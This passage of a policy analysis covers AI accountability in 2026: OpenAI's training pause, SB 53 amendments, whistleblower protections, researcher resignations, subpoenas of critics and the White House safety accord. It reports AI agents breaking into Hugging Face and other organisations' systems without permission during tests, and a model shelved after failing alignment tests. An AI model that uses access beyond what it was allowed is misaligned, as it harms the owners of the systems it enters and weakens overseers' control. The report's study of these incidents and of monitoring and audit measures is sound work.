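OpenAI's planned share sale gave it reasons both to slow down and to hurry. Its revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion, and 刘 reported that some investors were disappointed because Anthropic was growing much faster. A pause in training would not reassure them, but a second break-in could delay the sale and bring more lawsuits. It could also damage the company's reputation, especially with corporate customers who let its agents work inside their own systems.

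Some online commenters suspected that the pause was marketing, or that "paused for safety" would become a standard excuse for training runs that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily rule out either possibility. Another possible motive was to free up computing power for paying customers, since OpenAI was short of it by September.

OpenAI's own alarm is still the most likely explanation for most of what it did, and commercial fear of another accident probably added to that alarm. Its models had done something it had not expected and could not quickly detect. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this explanation best, because the stated reason was a failed internal test and OpenAI gave up a product. Subpoenas and lawsuits made another mistake riskier for the company, but no official had ordered the pause or the shelving.

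### The proposed changes to SB 53

On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against a year earlier. It wanted the state to require developers to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development and to monitor new models during training and testing for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). These changes address what went wrong in July, when OpenAI had monitoring tools but did not use them. Under such a law, failing to monitor the test could have been a violation.

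Darren Kimura, who runs AI Squared, a company that sells AI control systems, suspected another motive. He argued that the new duties would be expensive for smaller developers and could create a regulatory "moat" around established ones, though he accepted that the rules might both give OpenAI an advantage and be necessary. OpenAI had made a similar argument against state rules in 2025, when it warned Newsom that early-stage teams often could not absorb costs that large firms could. In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its own new safeguards had come at "great cost" and delayed its research.

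The burden on rivals would depend on which companies the new duties covered. If the duties had the same revenue threshold as most of SB 53, they would apply to companies such as Google, Meta and Anthropic, which can afford them, and would exempt most startups. The suspicion would be much stronger if California extended the duties to smaller developers.

OpenAI would still benefit in one way from a law, because it was already paying for the extra monitoring and its largest competitors would have to pay for it too. This is a selfish reason to support regulation, but such a law could also help safety, because a company is less likely to drop an expensive precaution that its rivals must also take. OpenAI made its request ten days before the end of August, when California's legislature stops passing most bills in election years, so there was little chance of a change before 2027.

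## Employees, whistleblowers and journalists

In late May 2026, OpenAI staff first noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. No employee is known to have alerted outsiders before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in in July. Often only employees could give such a warning, because no American law gives inspectors routine access to a developer's unreleased models.

Accountability through employees and the press works in three steps. An employee sees a danger and tells someone outside the company, often a journalist. The journalist checks the story and publishes it. The company then changes its behavior because it loses customers and recruits, or because a lawyer or an attorney general uses the story against it.

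Any of these steps can fail. The employee may fear losing a job or valuable shares, or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. The journalist may be unable to confirm a story about a model that only a few people have seen. News outlets can also do business with the company. Vox Media and The Atlantic both announced licensing deals with OpenAI in May 2024, although both have published damaging articles about it. A company with a popular product may also tolerate bad press. Two months after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had more customers than it could serve.

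Even when every step from disclosure to enforcement works, the process can take years. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to a team studying how to control superintelligence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it. State attorneys general cited an unfulfilled pledge on safety computing, presumably this one, when they sued OpenAI in October 2026.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

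Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the terms that month. According to her report, quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, the ban lasted for life, and admitting the agreement existed would violate it.

Employees who refused to sign could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused even though his equity was worth nearly $2 million (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*).

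Within a day or so of Piper's first article, Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause (Getahun, in *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*). Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may not have read them closely, but they make it harder to accept that he did not know about the clause.

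On May 23, less than a week after the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) adds that the company was releasing most former employees from the ban on criticism. OpenAI also removed the ban from its standard exit papers.

Several things stayed the same:

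- OpenAI did not release people whose agreements were mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to criticize them.
- Former employees still had to keep confidential information secret, so they could say that OpenAI was careless but could not necessarily publish the evidence.
- Outsiders could not check whether every eligible person had received the letter. As a commenter observed in *OpenAI Fallout*, a discussion on LessWrong, anyone still bound by an agreement would be unable to say so.
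- OpenAI did not change how it trained, tested or released any model.

This is still the clearest case of publicity changing a frontier developer's conduct. Within days, and without an order from any regulator, OpenAI gave up a means of controlling its critics. The case supports the accountability claim because the change depended on a free press.

The case was also unusually easy to resolve. Piper had unambiguous documents, and OpenAI could fix the problem with a letter. Every current employee had a financial interest in the outcome and could find work at a competitor. An employee who believes a test is unsafe usually has a much more technical complaint, and fixing the problem may mean delaying a valuable product.

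### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On June 4, 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that whistleblower laws did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked developers to:

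1. stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and stop threatening employees' vested money
2. create an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization
3. let employees discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets
4. not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

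OpenAI had already agreed to most of the first request. The fourth is the hardest for a company to accept, because employees would decide for themselves when the other channels had failed, and a well-meant disclosure could reveal how to get around a model's safeguards. No frontier developer is known to have agreed to it. But without something like it, an employee whose managers and regulators ignore a warning has nowhere else to take the evidence.

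The next month the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that protects investors. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required employees to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to give up the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such disclosures.

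This complaint had a firmer legal basis than the open letter. An SEC rule forbids impeding people from reporting possible securities violations, and the agency has enforced it against private companies. But in more than two years, the SEC has not publicly penalized OpenAI over the agreements or shown any other result, whereas Vox's reporting got one in less than a week.

### Dangers that are not illegal

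Suppose an engineer finds that a new model gives good advice on making a biological weapon and thinks the planned safeguards are too weak. Training the model is legal, and releasing it is also legal in most states. If the engineer tells a government official and the company fires him for it, whistleblower law may not protect him.

Federal law generally protects private employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from government employees. Most state laws protect only reports of legal violations. Sayidali and colleagues identify New York as the exception.

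California's SB 53 partly closed this gap for frontier developers. It protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, or use a contract to prevent such reports. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53.

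Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, give each person who makes a report monthly updates on their response, and brief their directors every quarter. If an employee sues and shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. This rule is valuable because a company can almost always offer another reason for a dismissal.

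Sayidali and colleagues criticize SB 53 for protecting safety warnings only if they concern catastrophic risks. This is a fair criticism of the act's first ground for protection, but the second covers reports of any violation of the act. A large developer breaks SB 53 if it ignores its own safety framework, and an employee can report that without predicting a disaster. California's general whistleblower law also protects ordinary staff who report suspected violations of a statute to the government. SB 53 therefore probably helps even employees its own protections don't cover, because it made more conduct illegal.

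SB 53 does not protect people who go to the press. If it had been in force in 2024, OpenAI could not have used an exit agreement to stop its risk staff from writing to the attorney general, but the act would not have stopped OpenAI from forbidding them to criticize the company in a newspaper.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover more employees and more dangers. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would extend the "substantial and specific" standard to the AI industry, protect internal reports as well as reports to the government, and stop companies from forcing disputes into private arbitration. An employee would only need to reasonably believe that the danger existed.

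The bill has barely advanced despite wide support. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* describes a letter from 22 groups urging Bill Cassidy, chair of the committee responsible for the bill, to back it. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists no action after the bill was referred to that committee on May 15, 2025. In June 2026 Grassley and Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. There was no sign by early December that these had become law, and if Congress does not pass them before January, supporters will have to reintroduce them.

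In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her objections had nothing to do with the firing. She denies the accusation. Neither outsiders nor employees deciding whether to speak up can tell who is right. SB 53 would probably not have protected her, because the harm she warned about was not catastrophic as the act defines it.

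### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he had quit Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and he accused both of gambling with people's lives in a race to build AI that improves itself.

He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of different failings. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had convinced themselves that they must win because no competitor would be as responsible. He also objected to private companies making such decisions alone.

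Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but that he worried about what the race would make it do later. His posts revealed no hidden accident or broken rule, so they are mostly evidence of what people inside the companies believe.

His colleagues supported him on that point. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (Stanciuc 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. He said companies continue because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

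Coxon's warnings don't fit well with skeptics' long-held suspicion that saying a product might end the world is a way to advertise its power. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. He still owned equity in OpenAI, but accusing OpenAI of recklessness seems unlikely to make it more valuable.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press. The software blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which Anthropic would keep building. His answer was candid, but it shows how little a public warning may accomplish when the company already accepts it. Journalists can embarrass a company by exposing a secret, but Anthropic's fear of its own technology was already public,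 and the company had an explanation ready for carrying on.

### The public and political response

Coxon's announcement had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024, which also accused his employer of neglecting safety, had 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that the world was "in peril", reached about a million people.

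In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) attributes the difference mainly to timing. By September most Americans opposed the rapid construction of data centers and worried about their electricity bills, so many were ready to believe the worst of AI companies. He also suggests that people may have found the warning more plausible simply because they kept seeing it. Either way, the size of the audience is not evidence that Coxon was right.

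Politicians reacted within two days. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the campaign for a moratorium on state AI laws a year earlier, called the risk "scary as hell". Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A week after the resignation, Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Another Republican, John Kennedy, was about to propose an AI "kill switch". But Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported that senators expected none of these bills to advance.

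Neither company is known to have made any decision about a model because of Coxon. OpenAI had already slowed some training after the Hugging Face break-in, and on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. His resignation probably had more effect on which positions senators could comfortably take. That could matter more in the long run, but only if Congress passes legislation.

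### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson led the writing of the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on October 3, he announced that he had quit after three and a half years at the company and called its culture "broken".

OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson argued that this "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026)). His main example was the Hugging Face break-in. He wanted AI companies to be as rigorous as nuclear plants, and thought OpenAI's rush from one launch to the next left too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

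OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Releasing models to the public has an advantage, since millions of users find problems that a small group of testers would miss. But this works only while each failure is small enough to recover from, and it works poorly for models that a company tests or uses internally, because the public can't find their faults.

Robinson's criticism is especially relevant to the state laws because his job involved writing much the same kind of report that SB 53 requires developers to publish. If he is right, a company can produce every required document and still be careless, because the problem is in how its managers make decisions.

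No change at OpenAI is known to have followed from his essay, which appeared after the company had announced its training pause.

### Whether worried employees should leave

Five days after Robinson's essay, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). Coxon had made a gentler appeal, asking researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or demand different conditions.

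Skilled researchers are scarce, so losing many of them would slow a developer down. Their presence also helps the company reassure governments and recruit other people who care about safety. A resignation gets more attention than an internal memo, particularly if it costs the employee money. Former employees can also speak more freely, although they soon lose touch with what the newest models can do.

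Hubinger agreed with Coxon but stayed, which suggests a case against leaving. If everyone who worries about extinction leaves, people who worry less will run the tests and decide whether a model is safe to release. Companies could fill many of the vacancies quickly. They would also lose the employees most likely to notice a danger and tell somebody.

The evidence from 2026 gives some support to staying at a developer over resigning publicly. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did badly in alignment tests, which employees had to design and run. None of the public resignations is known to have stopped a model. But OpenAI's own staff advised in June that there was no need to stop the hacking test that led to the break-in, so employing safety-minded people doesn't guarantee safe decisions.

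Whether an employee should stay probably depends on the job. Someone whose test results can block a release has a good reason to stay as long as managers act on those results. Coxon was helping to make models more capable, so he would have had much less reason to stay.

Employees can also pressure their companies without leaving. In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their leaders not to let the military use their models for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon anyway, but after criticism from staff and the public, it agreed within days to add wording against domestic surveillance. The Pentagon gave up less by accepting this wording than it would have by accepting Anthropic's terms, because it still expected to set the limits by reference to existing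 law.

In July more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, so the request came partly from company leaders. They wanted outside help because they did not think one company could safely leave the race by itself.

### Dismissals and subpoenas

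On October 1, 2026, OpenAI said it had parted ways with three researchers for mishandling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal reported that they were safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. OpenAI said they had broken "the trust essential to our work", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*.

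It did not say what the information was or who received it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) found no public statement from the researchers. Any responsible company would have acted if they had passed on details that could help somebody steal a model, but dismissing them for passing on evidence of a danger would discourage the next warning. SB 53 would probably not help them even if they had shared such evidence, because it does not list an outside safety group as a recipient.

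OpenAI has also used legal demands against critics who never worked there. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to Nathan Calvin's home with subpoenas for him and for Encode, where he is general counsel. Encode had criticized OpenAI's restructuring and was helping to promote SB 53, a bill the legislature had not yet passed. Calvin considered the subpoenas intimidation. He said OpenAI wanted his communications about the bill with lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

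The Midas Project received a similar subpoena. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said OpenAI demanded all the group's communications with journalists, lawmakers and former employees. A source inside a company has good reason to avoid a group that might have to hand over such messages.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the subpoenas were part of the company's defense against Elon Musk's lawsuit. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments, and OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk or another competitor was funding its critics. Kwon added that sending a sheriff's deputy was standard procedure. Calvin and Johnston both denied receiving money from Musk.

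Kwon's explanation justifies some of the questions. A company sued by a rival can reasonably ask whether that rival is funding an apparently independent group that has joined the case. The explanation does much less to show why OpenAI needed Calvin's correspondence with legislators about a safety bill. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and that he might be risking his career by saying so. He accepted that Musk was trying to harm OpenAI but warned it against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

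Calvin waited until SB 53 became law to tell the full story. Both groups kept criticizing OpenAI. The Midas Project brought its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex four months later, and Encode's lawyers helped write the 2026 assessment of OpenAI's restructuring. But small groups have to spend time and money answering a subpoena, and nobody can count the people who stayed out of the argument after seeing what happened to Calvin.

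## The White House accord and the bills the Senate blocked

Frontier developers made safety promises at the White House before any American law dealt specifically with their models. In July 2023, three months before Biden's executive order, seven companies promised him they would test new models before release, among other things. Trump revoked the order but, like Biden, sought promises from the industry. On September 29, 2026, he signed an accord with six companies, and on the same day one senator stopped a bill that would have imposed legal duties on developers.

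### The 2023 commitments

The first seven signatories were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) describes the commitments as meant to ensure that AI products are safe before release. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

Of the eight commitments, the three most relevant to catastrophic risk were to test models for dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, share information about risks with governments and other companies, and protect unreleased model weights. The companies intended to keep their commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The companies faced no penalty for breaking these commitments, and nobody was responsible for checking compliance.

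In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They then looked for evidence on each indicator in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

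The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that joined in September.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but with 11 zeros and no perfect scores it can't be above 21%, so the lower figure is probably right. The next weakest area, at 34%, was rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared nonpublic information with the government, which they did through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

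A score of zero means that a company published no adequate evidence, not that it broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons for not disclosing how it protects its model weights. In other ways the scoring is lenient. The highest average, 92% for labeling AI-generated audio and images, came partly from companies whose models produce neither. Every company reported what its models could do, but customers would want that information even without the commitment.

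The study therefore can't show how many promises the companies broke, or what they would have done had they made none. But it does show a serious weakness in relying on such promises, because seventeen months after the first companies signed, outsiders could confirm only about half of what the average company had promised.

### What the companies signed in 2026

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the people who signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed in 2023, did not sign this time. Trump published the two-page document, one page of which is signatures, on his social network.

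Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of protection:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
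3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they identify.

The word "should" matters because lawyers usually read it as advice, whereas "shall" creates a duty. The signatories did commit to the measures whether or not these become law. But the accord has no penalty or enforcer, and it doesn't require anyone to publish an audit.

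Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump added that it is very hard for somebody to "get into these models" because they are so complex. If that is true, it is a problem for the accord's third layer, which depends on outsiders getting into the models.

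The hacking clause is the most specific part of the accord, and it is there because of recent incidents. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, Meta had disclosed a similar testing incident, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission.

The second layer would help only if managers listen to it. On the day of the signing, as Duball notes, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face break-in. A formal review team is harder to ignore than a worried employee, especially if it also reports to the board, but its members still work for the company they are checking.

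Some signatories already had parts of this system. OpenAI's nonprofit board has a safety committee that can halt releases, an arrangement the attorneys general of California and Delaware protected in their 2025 agreements. Anthropic already gave outside evaluators unusual access. The accord could change more at xAI, which publishes only a minimal safety framework, or at Meta, which refused to sign the European code of practice. Meta was probably more willing to sign the accord because no regulator could use it against the company.

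### The December deadlines

The accord contained no dates. On December 3 the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
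| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors, which would check whether the company is keeping its promises |

The White House statement names SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI.

The companies set a deadline for hiring an auditor but not for completing an audit. The last item is weaker still. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim to" have the committee meet. The standards due in January are "internal", so presumably each company will write its own, much as developers do under California's SB 53. None of the deadlines had passed by December 5.

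Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force. Its three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo supplied the case for labeling Anthropic a supply chain risk; Scott Kupor, a former managing partner of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025. The task force can summon companies to meetings and publicize their promises, but the accord gives it no power to punish a company that misses a deadline. Officials could still use other powers, and after the export controls and the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic at least has reason to take that possibility seriously.

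### The Warner and Kennedy bills

On the day of the signing, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board. The bill would have required developers to provide access to new models 45 days before release and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours in some cases. Ted Cruz objected, which was enough to block it.

Warner's bill would have required developers to give the government early access, which is now voluntary. Under Trump's June order, they may provide up to 30 days of access, but they don't have to, as De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. The bill would have added 15 days, but removing the right to refuse would have mattered more. It also set a 30-day deadline for incident reports. California's deadline is shorter, but its definition of an incident is so narrow that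 the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify.

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked a bill from fellow Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana. Kennedy wanted an AI "kill switch", a way to shut down a dangerous system. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required something similar.

Both objections fit the senators' records. Cruz had argued during the 2025 moratorium fight that regulation would impede the market, and his alarm about AI earlier in September evidently did not lead him to support Warner's bill. Paul has long opposed giving federal officials new powers over private business, and the ability to switch off a company's main product would be a major new power.

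The bills themselves are also open to reasonable objections. A fixed 45-day wait would delay a harmless model as much as a dangerous one, and developers now release models every few months. The government would need enough skilled testers to use the time well, and CAISI's budget was only $10 million a year. A kill switch might let an official shut down a service that hospitals and businesses depend on, or give a hacker a way to do so. A committee could have dealt with most of these problems by amending the bills.

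The administration's alternative was to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, an approach the vice president praised at the announcement, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that technological advances had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach.

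### What a blocked request shows

Warner and Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote unless a senator objects. The Senate routinely uses this procedure for uncontroversial business. Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the Internal Revenue Service, passed the Senate at about the same time (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

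An objection shows only one senator's opinion. The other 99 might all have supported the bill, or most might have opposed it and been glad that Cruz's objection let them avoid a vote. Sponsors often make the request expecting it to fail, because it attracts attention and forces an opponent to object in public.

A full vote would have been much harder to arrange, because the majority leader would have had to give the bill floor time. Democrats and their allies had 47 seats, so even with all their votes, Warner would have needed at least 13 Republicans to overcome a filibuster. The bill would then have had to pass the House and get past a president opposed to regulation.

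The stalled negotiations on another bill are better evidence of a law's prospects in the Senate than Cruz's objection is, because the senators involved wanted a law and still could not agree on one. In mid-September senators from both parties were considering a duty of care for AI developers. The commerce secretary could have asked a company to prove that it was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the morning of the accord, and that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the election.

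### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

Critics of the accord object that each company chooses and pays its own auditor, so it can favor lenient auditors and drop those that find too much. Financial auditing has had this problem for a long time. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Andersen approved misleading accounts, and Enron collapsed the next year.

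Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, but American companies still choose their own financial auditors. The law now requires those auditors to register with a public board that inspects their work, and it limits what else they can sell to a client. Auditors also follow published standards, and investors can read their opinions. Letting companies choose their auditors therefore isn't fatal on its own, but the accord is weak because it has none of these other protections.

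The scope of an audit also matters. An auditor might only read a company's policies, or might interview staff, inspect internal systems and test whether a monitoring tool raises an alarm. The company could call either one an independent audit, and if it doesn't publish the result, customers and legislators can't tell which kind it bought.

Londono (2026) views the framework more favorably in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He calls it a positive step in many ways and sees it as a path toward a standard for self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions unanswered.

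The best argument for the accord is speed. Illinois will not require audits until January 2028, and Congress has passed no frontier safety law. If the companies keep to their dates, all six will have auditors a year before the Illinois requirement begins. Auditors will also gain experience that legislators can use when they write binding standards.

The accord could later become law, as its signatories acknowledged in the text. Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start". Safety frameworks are a precedent, since developers published them voluntarily for more than two years before California's SB 53 made them compulsory. But SB 53 mostly required what the leading companies were already doing, and a federal law modeled on the accord might do the same.

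A voluntary accord can also delay legislation by giving politicians evidence that they have acted. According to Duball, Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. It is too early to know whether the accord has delayed any legislation, since the Senate talks had stalled before anyone signed it.

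On balance, the accord is worth having if the audits are rigorous. The most useful improvement would be for each company to publish its auditor's name and the audit's scope and main conclusions, with security details removed. The companies could do this without waiting for Congress, and it would correct the main fault that Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 commitments.

### How a promise can become enforceable

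A company faces no penalty just for breaking a voluntary commitment, but it can be penalized for deceptive statements about it. Federal law forbids deceptive business practices, and every state has a similar law. The FTC considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decisions. The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

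Facebook is the best-known example. The FTC accused it of breaking privacy promises it had made voluntarily, and in 2012 the company accepted a binding order that forbade it to misrepresent its privacy practices. The FTC later found that Facebook had violated the order, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty.

The FTC or a state attorney general could likewise sue a company that misstates how it has carried out the accord, for example by telling customers that an independent auditor has approved its controls when the auditor has only read its policies. Eight attorneys general already cited an unfulfilled pledge about computing power for safety work in their October suits against OpenAI. The FTC seems less likely to act while the administration is relying on self-policing. When Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he listed the Justice Department,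 the FBI and the CIA but not the FTC.

Securities law protects investors in a similar way. A company may not make false statements, or misleading partial ones, about facts that a reasonable investor would consider important. Google's owner Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia are already publicly traded, and Anthropic and OpenAI have been preparing to sell shares to the public. The rules are especially strict for the registration statement a company files before such a sale. If it contains an important falsehood, investors can sue the company even if the mistake was honest.

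This makes lawyers cautious. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that its models' autonomy could increase the potential for harm. Such warnings inform the public and protect the company, because investors can't easily complain later that it hid the risk.

Vague promises are hard to enforce under either kind of law. A court would probably treat "we take safety seriously" as ordinary boasting, and a company could dispute what "should" requires. The December promises are more useful because a company either has an external auditor on December 31 or doesn't. But missing the date would not prove deception if the company had intended to meet it. A company could also openly abandon the accord without deceiving anyone. Investors would normally have to show that a false statement cost them money, which may be impossible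 if a dangerous practice never affects the share price.

### What the companies proposed in November

The accord's four layers set no limit on how capable a model may become and no conditions for stopping a training run. The companies went further on their own two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also will not release new frontier models to the general public until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable.

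These steps are costly for a company that is competing for customers and preparing to sell shares, but their effect on safety may be small. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A six-week delay at one company makes so little difference partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues.

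On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before going beyond each limit. The Next Web reported that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. The proposal is more ambitious than Anthropic's delay, but it committed OpenAI to nothing unless its competitors agreed. OpenAI had shown more restraint in September, when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in alignment tests.

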